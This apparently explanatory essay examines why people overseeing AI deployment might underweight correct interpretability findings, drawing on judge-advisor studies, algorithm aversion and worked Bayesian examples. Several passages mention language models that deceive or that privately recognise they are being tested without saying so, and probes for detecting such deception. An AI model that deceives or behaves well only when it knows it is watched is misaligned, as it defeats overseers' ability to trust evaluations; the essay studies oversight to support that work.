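# Why human overseers may ignore perfect interpretability evidence when making deployment decisions

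## What it means to ignore correct evidence about a model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model reaches its outputs. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers and turns the result back into text. It learns the rules it follows during training, so its developers never write them down. They can read every number inside the model, but they can't interpret the raw numbers. Interpretability methods turn some of these numbers into something a person can use, such as a marked-up picture or an estimate of whether the model is lying.

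Many researchers hope that this work will help overseers, the people who decide, or advise on, whether an AI model should be put into use or kept in use. A deployment decision is the choice to release a model, hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Some pre-release reviews already include interpretability. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as part of its search for unwanted behaviour.

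A correct finding about a model protects nobody if the people deciding whether to release the model give it too little weight. No study appears to have tested this directly by showing those people correct findings about a language model's internals. The evidence comes from related settings, where people take advice from strangers, read medical scans with an AI system's help, or inspect faulty image classifiers. Interpreting this evidence requires care about what "ignoring" means.

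### Kinds of interpretability evidence

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. It is one form of feature attribution, which scores each piece of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its influence on the prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from CT scans and highlights an artifact outside the lung. A doctor can see that something has gone wrong without knowing any computer science.

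A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes a text. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum of the activations, to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80% of the time on models above 7 billion, and over 90% of the time on versions of those models built for step-by-step reasoning.

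A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether a human or an AI wrote a passage. Along with the verdict, the interface shows the most influential features, each with a short description, its contribution to the result, and the words that activated it highlighted in the passage.

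Circuits are groups of components that carry out a computation together. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives the example of a language model that sorts a list. If researchers have correctly found the component that compares items, they should be able to swap two chosen items in the output by interfering with that component.

Some recent interpretability tools describe a model's activations in plain sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports using one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the activations showed that the model believed it was being tested, although it never wrote this. This matters to an overseer because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Overseers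 may also come to need such findings more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may catch less.

### Correct, believed, understood and relevant

Here, "perfect" interpretability evidence means only that the evidence is correct about the model. The overseer may not believe or understand it, and it may be irrelevant to the decision.

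One reason overseers may ignore correct evidence is that they don't believe it. The team that ran the analysis may know that it is sound, while an overseer elsewhere sees only a claim. Orgad and colleagues point out that people will not act on explanations they perceive as unreliable, for instance because repeating the analysis with a different random seed changes the explanation. Outsiders often have even less to go on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises AI companies for not making structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Evidence is legible when people outside the team that produced it can check it and find it convincing, and correct evidence can easily be illegible.

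An explanation can be correct without helping people understand the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model does, but Orgad and colleagues stress that a faithful explanation can still be unusable. For example, learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" doesn't bring a developer any closer to fixing a fault, even if it is true. Fok and Weld similarly point out that printing all the weights of a large linear model would be perfectly accurate but would help almost nobody check an answer.

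Evidence must also be relevant to a decision before an overseer can be said to ignore it. A correct account of how a model sorts lists gives an overseer no reason to block the model, so releasing it after reading the account does not ignore the evidence. The same evidence can be relevant to one decision and not another. The highlighted artifact outside the lung does not settle whether this patient has cancer, since the model may be right for the wrong reason, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a hospital should use the model at all. Fok and Weld doubt that most explanations help with individual cases, but they explicitly limit their argument to such cases and think explanations may be better suited to audits. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from one setting to the other.

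### Measuring the use of advice

Psychologists study how people use information from others with the judge-advisor experiment. A person, the judge, first estimates some quantity, say the distance between two cities. The judge then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

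If a judge estimates a distance at 400 km, is advised that it is 600 km and settles on 460 km, the judge has moved 60 of the 200 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. In studies, judges tend to give advice less weight than its quality warrants. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than equally good or better advice.

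Many decisions are yes or no, so researchers can't measure reliance as the share of the distance a person moves toward the advice. They count right and wrong answers instead. Underreliance means rejecting or underweighting correct advice or evidence, and overreliance means accepting incorrect advice or evidence. Appropriate reliance requires people to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

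Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that about half measured it with two separate rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement does not reveal whether the person relied on the AI. The failure that matters most here is when a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and keeps the wrong answer, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls "incorrect self-reliance".

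An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepts every piece of advice always follows correct advice but never overrides wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right.

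With perfect evidence, only the first rate applies, since there are no wrong findings to reject. In real work, overseers see both right and wrong findings and usually can't tell in advance which are which. A remedy that only makes overseers more willing to accept findings would do well in a study of perfect evidence but could do harm in practice.

### How much weight is right

To call a weight too low, one needs a standard. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one for the judge-advisor experiment. They assume that the judge's errors and the adviser's errors are independent of each other and unbiased, so that neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Call the average squared error of a person's estimates their error variance. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the final answer has an error variance of

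(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × adviser's error variance

and this is smallest when

w = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance).

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, the advice should therefore get a weight of 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, the weight should be 0.75. An adviser who never errs has an error variance of zero, so the weight should be 1, which is the benchmark for perfect evidence.

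Judges have to weight advice using the error variances they believe in, which may be wrong. Bednarik and Schultze also calculate what happens when a judge misjudges the difference in ability. Suppose that two people are equally good, but the judge thinks the adviser's error variance is three times her own. She will give the advice a weight of 0.25. This reduces her error variance to 62.5% of its original value, but plain averaging would have reduced it to 50%. She has applied the right formula to a false belief about how her accuracy compares with her adviser's. An observer who sees only the weight of 0.25 can't distinguish her from someone who knows the adviser is just as good and discounts the advice anyway.

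### Two overseers who release the same model

The same problem arises in a deployment decision. Suppose an interpretability tool correctly flags a model as unsafe. Two overseers each start out thinking the model is 5% likely to be unsafe, and each will block the release if their estimate reaches 50%.

The first overseer accepts that the tool never errs, so the flag should raise their estimate from 5% to 100%. Instead, the overseer raises it only 40% of the way, to 5 + 0.4 × 95 = 43%, and the model ships.

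The second overseer uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but believes that the tool flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the overseer expects 50 to be unsafe, and expects the tool to flag 45 of those along with 95 of the 950 safe models. Since only 45 of the 140 flags would be correct, the overseer concludes that this flagged model has a 32% chance of being unsafe, and deploys it too.

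Only the first overseer failed to draw the conclusion that their own beliefs required, but the second looks more stubborn when measured by weight of advice. The second overseer's move from 5% to 32% covers just 0.29 of the distance to certainty, compared with 0.40 for the first.

Both overseers became far more worried after the finding, so the release alone doesn't show that either of them ignored it. The release depended partly on the 50% threshold, which makes sense only for someone who considers releasing an unsafe model exactly as bad as holding back a safe one. An overseer who thinks releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad should block at 10%, and both overseers would have stopped the model at that threshold.

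Better evidence about the tool's accuracy would change only the second overseer's decision. If this overseer saw good evidence that the tool wrongly flags only 1% of safe models, the same calculation would give 83%, and the overseer would stop the release. The first overseer already thinks the tool is infallible, so better documentation would make no difference.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They argue that counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice mixes up two tasks: forming accurate beliefs about how often the source is right, and making the best choice given those beliefs and the case at hand. People who misjudge a source may need figures on its past accuracy, while people who know its accuracy and still choose badly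 may need stronger incentives, a clearer display or a procedure that makes them engage with the evidence.

Fok and Weld object to the same definition because it grades people by outcomes. A patient who chose the best doctor in the world and had bad luck would count as having chosen inappropriately. They would rather judge people by whether they followed the party that could be expected to do better. The second overseer fares better by this standard, but only if 90% and 10% were reasonable estimates. An overseer who could have looked up the tool's record and didn't has less of an excuse.

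### Telling bias from doubt

One way to separate the two is to tell people exactly how accurate the source is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) did this with 500 people in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A computer picked one of two decks at random and drew a card from it. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, so they could work out how likely the card was to have come from each deck. They still underreacted to strong signals and overreacted to weak ones. The switch came at a card that should have left them 64% sure which deck it came from.

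The researchers measure the strength of a signal by its log odds, S, and find that people respond as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. By that formula, someone who should be 95% sure ends up about 88% sure, a much smaller shortfall than the first overseer's. The strongest cards in the experiment justified only about 95% confidence, so it doesn't show how people treat a source they know to be infallible. Simple distrust doesn't explain the whole pattern well, because people who suspected the cards were uninformative would have underreacted to weak signals too.

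In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of two other people, even though the feedback about the accuracy of past judgments was the same in both cases. This points towards bias, but neither an inflated view of oneself nor better access to one's own reasons adequately explained the difference.

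Telling people how accurate a source is may not be enough, because they can doubt what they're told. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that some apparent errors of reasoning are what we would expect from a perfectly rational person who isn't sure that a source works as described. The paper cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the information they had. In Noor and Yang's model, a person with such doubts combines two possibilities, the source as stated and some alternative, weighting them by how much they trust the statement.

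The second overseer's figures fit this model exactly. Suppose the developers say that their tool never errs. The overseer thinks this claim has an 80% chance of being true, and that if it is false, the tool flags half of all models at random. An unsafe model then has a 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% chance of being flagged, and a safe one has a 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance. A flag also makes the overseer trust the tool less. The overseer expects only 5 models in 100 to be unsafe, so a flawless tool would flag 5 in 100, while a random one would flag 50. Seeing a flag therefore lowers the overseer's confidence in the developers' claim from 80% to 29%.

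Researchers can't distinguish this overseer from the first one by recording only whether people followed correct evidence. They also have to ask participants, both before and after showing them the finding, how accurate they believe the source to be.

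## Estimating historical dates with a stranger's advice

Much of what psychologists know about underweighted advice comes from studies in which people guess dates. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 events from the last 300 years. The students then went through the questions again, saw their own first answer beside another student's, and gave a final answer. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 answers from earlier students. Participants earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a financial reason to use the advice well, but they never saw the correct dates.

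One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. In the paper's example, the participant's first answer is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830, 75 years earlier. On average, participants gave advice a weight of 0.27. Someone who did that here would move about 20 years towards the advice and settle on 1885. The canal actually opened in 1869, so the best weight would have been

(1869 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.48,

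which is close to plain averaging. Yaniv calculated the best weight in this way for every answer, and the average came to 0.44.

Of the 30 students, 28 gave advice an average weight below 0.5, so a few stubborn people don't explain the gap. Poor advice doesn't explain it either, since the advisers' answers were off by 49.6 years on average and the students' own first answers by 56.1.

Other experiments gave similar results, though often with somewhat higher weights. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in total, the average weight of advice is 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because statistical tests suggest that some studies with low weights are missing from the data. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises the average.

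Yaniv's advisers were students who made ordinary mistakes. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing perfect evidence, although its experiments had a different purpose. People estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw the "other participant's answer", which on most questions was the correct figure. They gave it an average weight of between 0.16 and 0.23, depending on the experiment. They had no way of knowing that it was correct, but a weight of about 0.5 would have been sensible given what the researchers had told them. They gave very little weight to a correct answer that looked like just another opinion, and a correct interpretability finding may look like that to an overseer who can't check it.

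### Knowledge and distance

Yaniv split the 30 students in half by the accuracy of their first answers. The more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33.

People who know more can reasonably give a stranger's advice less weight, since they have less to learn from it. But the more knowledgeable half were off by 46.3 years on average, barely better than the advisers. If these averages fairly reflect the size of each side's errors, the formula for the best weight gives about 0.47 for the more knowledgeable half and 0.64 for the rest. By this estimate, both groups gave advice roughly half the weight they should have.

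Overseers tend to resemble the more knowledgeable half, because they have usually seen a good deal of other evidence about the model by the time an interpretability finding reaches them. Their authority may make matters worse. Soll and his co-authors proposed in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011) that power makes people more confident and therefore more inclined to discount advice. The effect of knowledge may not hold for every task, however, since Trouche and colleagues found no relation between people's accuracy and the weight they gave advice.

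In a second study, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from each participant's first answer. A computer searched a pool of 120 real answers for one that was near, at a middling distance or far away (on average 24, 50 and 94 years). Among the more knowledgeable students, the weight of advice fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 for middling and 0.17 for far. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear pattern (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). In a third study, with 76 people, Yaniv created the advice by adding a set number of years to a participant's own answer or subtracting it. The weight fell with distance in both groups, though less steeply.

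Yaniv suggests that a knowledgeable person who meets a very different opinion concludes that the adviser must be wrong, while a less knowledgeable person is more willing to doubt their own answer. Someone who is usually close to the truth is often right to blame the adviser. But the findings most able to change a deployment decision are far from what the overseer already believes. An overseer who is confident that a model is honest has the most to learn from correct evidence that it is deceptive, but is also the most likely to dismiss that evidence as a tool error.

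People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. In Yaniv's second study, a weight of 0.33 on advice 24 years away amounts to a move of about 8 years, while a weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away amounts to about 16. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, also found in six experiments that people moved further when the advice was further away. Very near advice got a low weight because people often kept their first answer, but it made them more confident in that answer. An alarming finding should therefore move an overseer further than a mild one would, while still leaving them a long way from the truth. A reassuring finding may leave their estimate unchanged and make them surer of it.

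### How much accuracy people lose

Yaniv's participants lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8 after they saw another student's answer. The best weight for the advice was, on average, 0.17 higher than the weight they gave it. Adding 0.17 every time would have reduced their errors by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv concludes that considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly right.

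Under the formula for error variance, a judge who gives a weight of 0.27 to advice from an equally accurate and independent adviser cuts their error variance to 61% of its original value. Plain averaging would cut it to 50%, so the judge who discounts advice still gets almost four fifths of the benefit of averaging.

This reassuring result depends on the adviser being as fallible as the judge. The more accurate the advice, the more accuracy a judge loses by discounting it. If the adviser is always right, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.27 keeps 73% of the original error, while adopting the advice would remove all of it.

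People also lose more accuracy by favouring their own opinion when they have several advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) call the loss "considerable" and say it is greater with more advisers because people give the advisers' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. A person with eight independent advisers, each as accurate as they are, should give their own opinion only a ninth of the weight.

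People also choose advice in a self-serving way. Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* found that people given two, four or eight advisers ignored the opinions furthest from their own. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy, but only if they are outliers from the group as a whole. An overseer who receives reports from several teams could make the same mistake by ignoring the most worrying one, even if it is close to what the other teams found.

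Underweighting advice can reverse a yes-or-no decision even when it has a small effect on the estimate. Suppose an overseer thinks a model has a 10% chance of failing badly after release, an equally competent colleague thinks 40%, and the company holds back any model above 20%. If the overseer gives the colleague's view a weight of 0.27, the estimate rises to 18% and the company releases the model. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 25% and the company holds the model back. The decision changes only because the threshold lies between the two estimates.

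### Choosing one opinion

An average weight of 0.27 could mean that everybody moves about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. In Yaniv's first study, the weight was roughly 0.3 or lower for 58% of answers and roughly 0.7 or higher for 22%, which leaves only 20% near the middle.

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared choosing one of the two estimates with averaging them. Which strategy works better depends on how likely the judge is to spot the better estimate, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. Averaging was better in a wide range of common situations. People tended to choose anyway, and most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

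Compromise plays a bigger role in a larger analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which sorted over 100,000 answers from 49 studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies people declined advice more often. Complete adoption was relatively uncommon. Compromising does little harm with most advice, because averaging it with one's own estimate usually works well, but the only right response to perfect evidence is to adopt it completely.

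People can discount advice even after seeing that the adviser is good. In one of the studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could track the adviser's accuracy as well as their own. They responded to the quality of the advice, but they discounted good advice as well as poor advice. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

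If overseers treat interpretability tools the same way, one early false alarm could reduce their trust in a tool more than one early success would increase it. They would then give the tool's later warnings too little weight, even if every one were correct. A good track record would help, but participants in these studies still gave good advisers too little weight.

### Why people discount advice

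Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but can't see the reasons behind the adviser's. A student who answers 1905 may remember something about steamships or the British Empire, but sees only a number when the adviser answers 1830. This fits the finding that more knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can recall more reasons for their own answers.

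Yaniv prefers this account to one based on pride or commitment, because his participants answered in private, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify themselves. Overseers work under the opposite conditions, and one who has already told colleagues that a model is ready has to admit a mistake to change course. Even if Yaniv is right about his students, commitment could lead overseers to give advice even less weight than the students did.

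If hidden reasons are the main cause, people should discount advice less when the adviser shows its reasons. A warning that a model is deceptive should then carry more weight if it includes the internal features that led to it, provided the overseer understands those features.

Trouche and colleagues tested this explanation by deceiving participants on one of the eight life-expectancy questions. They showed participants an arbitrary number and said it was their own earlier answer, then presented their real earlier answer as somebody else's advice. Of 99 people, 76 said they hadn't noticed the switch. If these people trusted their own opinions because they remembered the reasons for them, they should have favoured their real answer even when it was labelled as a stranger's, but they gave it a weight of only 0.39.

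That is still higher than the 0.23 they gave to advice on the other questions, so remembered reasons may have played some part. Familiarity may also have contributed, since people find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before. The next experiment therefore used two numbers that the participant had given earlier, one of them for a different country. The weight on the participant's real answer fell to 0.26. Soll and Mannes had also swapped the labels on some of their questions, and their participants likewise relied more on whichever number they believed to be their own.

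People might instead make up reasons for whatever they take to be their own opinion. Making up reasons should take time, so Trouche and colleagues asked another group to answer as quickly as possible. This group discounted advice just as much. But the test was weak, because they were only slightly faster than an unhurried group, taking 5.4 seconds per question instead of 6.3.

The swaps show that people favour an opinion because they think it is theirs, at least when they have only weak reasons for it. Few participants can have had strong reasons for their guess at life expectancy in Brazil. If this favouritism explains most discounting of advice, showing the adviser's reasons would help only a little. Having overseers read the evidence before they commit to a view would help more.

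Trouche and colleagues think that discounting advice is a quick way for people to protect themselves from bad information. Other people have their own interests and may be careless or dishonest, so it makes sense to be wary of a claim that conflicts with what one already believes.

In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery used computer simulations to test whether such caution would help. Each simulation had 1,000 agents that made 60 estimates apiece, combining their own estimate with another agent's. Every agent gave advice a fixed weight. Over 100 generations, the more accurate agents were more likely to pass their weight on to the next generation.

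With equally able and honest advisers, the best weight was 0.5. When somewhat less than 1% of the advice was wildly misleading, the agents evolved to give advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3, which is about what people do in many experiments. Weights in the same range evolved when advice was honest but about 30% noisier than an agent's own estimates. Some discounting evolved even among honest and equally able agents if they expressed their confidence on different scales. These simulations show that discounting advice can be useful, but not that people do it for this reason. Unlike people, the simulated agents also couldn't learn which advisers were good or notice implausible advice.

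People give less weight to advice when they think the adviser might mislead them. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* describes an experiment in which participants guessed dates with help from two advisers, whose answers came from the same random process. The instructions said that one adviser always tried to help and the other sometimes tried to mislead. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving their final answer. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the helpful adviser and 0.48 if it came from the other. In a second experiment, which used groups of advisers, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44. The samples were small, with 17 and 46 people after exclusions, and the evidence for the second difference was borderline.

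By analogy, an overseer might find nothing wrong with an interpretability report and still give it less weight because of who wrote it. The overseer might suspect, for example, that the team exaggerates risks to win a bigger budget. Better evidence about the model would not remove that suspicion, but a check by someone with no stake in the decision might.

If people discount advice out of caution, reasons should help when the overseer can follow them and finds them strong. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019) explains that a good argument can show people that a conclusion they found implausible fits with things they already believe or are willing to accept on trust. Trust in the source should also help, even without an argument. Overseers would still give little weight to correct evidence if they could neither follow it nor trust its source.

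These explanations can be true together, because people may discount advice to be cautious and do so by favoring their own opinions. The label swaps count against the idea that hidden reasons explain all discounting. But participants in the swap experiments, like those in Yaniv's studies, saw only numbers, so none of these experiments shows how people respond to a strong argument against an opinion they already hold. Interpretability researchers hope to create that situation.

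### An adviser with a better view

An interpretability tool also differs from Yaniv's advisers because it draws on activations that the overseer has never seen, whereas the students all knew roughly the same history. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, in *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), studied advisers of this kind by asking people to estimate how many objects a jar contained. The viewing angle made a large difference. From above, people could count the ends of upright cylinders, but they couldn't tell how deep a pile of disks was, so the side view was better for disks.

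To check that people could recognize the better view, the researchers first asked 200 participants which of two views would produce better estimates. Their preferences largely matched the views that had led to smaller errors. In the main experiment, another group estimated the contents of a jar, then saw an adviser's estimate and the angle from which the adviser had looked. Among the 200 who believed the adviser was human, the average weight of advice was between 0.38 and 0.39 for every type of object. People gave more weight to advisers who had a better view than their own, but the average weight stayed below the best weight whether the adviser's view was better or worse.

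People discount advice less, though they still discount it, when they recognise that the adviser is better placed to answer the question. Overseers may find this harder to recognise with interpretability evidence. Looking down into a jar is obviously a good way to count cylinders, but it is less obvious to an overseer who has read hundreds of a model's honest-looking answers that a probe is a better way to check whether the model is lying. The overseer may need evidence of the probe's accuracy on other models before giving it even the modest extra weight that people gave to advice based on a better view of a jar.

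## Advice from algorithms and from people

Overseers usually receive interpretability findings as the output of a program, such as a probe's score. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people give advice more weight when they think it came from a program rather than a person. They averaged many people's estimates so that they could truthfully attribute the advice to either source.

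In the first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and then gave a final answer. One group read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, while the other read that it was the average of those estimates. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, although the participants couldn't know that. In later experiments, people predicted where ten songs would rank in the next music chart and how much somebody would like a possible date.

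| What people estimated | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much somebody would like a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, at a university | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave advice 0.12 to 0.16 more weight when it was said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and her co-authors asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give 0.14 more weight to the human advice.

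If this carries over to release decisions, an overseer might give more weight to "the probe gives this model a high deception score" than to "the interpretability team thinks this model is deceptive", even when both report the same finding.

But people can prefer an algorithm's advice and still underuse it more than they underuse a person's. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 earlier estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. The researchers put the best weight at 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants gave them 0.34 and 0.24, falling short by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person. Similarly, an overseer could trust a flawless tool more than any colleague and still trust it far too little.

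### Having an opinion and being an expert

Participants in another of these experiments estimated where a US state ranked by its number of departing airline passengers. Before they began, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale). But people were more confident in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53), which suggests that they chose the algorithm less often over their own judgment because they thought well of themselves, not because they distrusted it. Overseers can always rely on their own judgment, and they may find it harder to give up than these participants did, because the participants chose before making any estimate.

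Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their work. Both groups estimated the man's weight and three probabilities, including the chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public again relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. The professionals relied little on either. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from a person.

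The two groups differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public group. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the specialists who review AI models share the general public's preference for algorithms.

It is also unclear whether technical knowledge helps. In the first experiment, people who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight. In the experiment with the professionals, people who said they were more familiar with algorithms gave less weight to advice from both algorithms and people. Overseers at an AI company are likely to be good with numbers and familiar with algorithms.

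### After the algorithm makes a mistake

Unlike these participants, those in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) learned how accurate the algorithm was before they decided how far to trust it. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read past students' applications and predicted how each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

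One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of its own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

The model was more accurate, with an average error of 22 percentile points against 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people ranked states by number of airline passengers, although their errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and another person.

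Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a person's, and for 610 of them the model did better. This group was among the least likely to choose the model. Four of the studies had a comparison group that hadn't seen the model perform. In three of those four, even people who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than the comparison group.

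People judged their own mistakes more gently than the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own predictions, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

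Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest study, people who hadn't seen the model perform expected it to give the exact rank of 30 states out of 50, but it managed 6. They also expected to get 17 exactly right themselves, but people managed about 2. Learning that the model was worse than they had hoped was therefore no reason to switch to their own estimates, which were even less accurate. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

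Participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues also thought that people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may be why they forgave a person's error more easily than a model's. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed a different explanation, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* Human forecasters' performance varies more than that of models, and people may accept the risk of a very bad forecast for the chance of a very good one.

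These findings are compatible with those of Logg and colleagues, who point out that before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. But people don't always turn against a machine that errs. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make a mistake.

### One known false alarm

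Overseers may therefore trust an interpretability tool more than they trust human reviewers at first, but stop doing so when they learn of its first mistake. They might then go back to reading the model's answers themselves, even if that misses more unsafe models than the tool does.

How much one false alarm should lower an overseer's trust depends on the tool's record. The overseer in the earlier example uses Bayes' rule and blocks a release when the probability that the model is unsafe reaches 50%. With a tool that wrongly flags 1% of safe models, a flag left this overseer 83% sure that the model was unsafe.

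Suppose the 1% false-alarm rate comes from tests in which the tool flagged two of 200 safe models. If the tool then wrongly flags another safe model, the rate rises to 3 in 201, or about 1.5%, and the overseer should still be 76% sure that the next model it flags is unsafe. An overseer who overreacts and assumes a rate of 10% will be only 32% sure, and will release the model.

But if the overseer has seen results for just ten safe models and the tool flagged one of them, 10% is a sensible estimate. The overseer could then reasonably release the model, even if this particular flag was correct. A long public record of tests would prevent this kind of doubt about a good tool, provided overseers looked at the whole record and not only the latest failure.

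Participants in Dietvorst's studies saw 10 or 15 predictions, most of them wrong by some margin, and had to rely entirely on the model or entirely on a person. The studies therefore don't show how people would respond to a single false alarm. The researchers also didn't test a model many times more accurate than people, and they expect that a large enough advantage would persuade people to rely on the model.

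Overseers may also count a correct warning as a false alarm. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result each time, but nobody can look up whether a language model is deceptive. If a probe correctly flags a deceptive model, but the model behaves well during a week of testing, the team may conclude that the probe was wrong and trust it less.

### What overseers hear about the source

When people don't know an adviser's track record, they rely on how others describe the adviser. In the 129 datasets behind the average weight of 0.39, people gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers presented as low quality, 0.37 to those presented neutrally and 0.48 to those presented as high quality.

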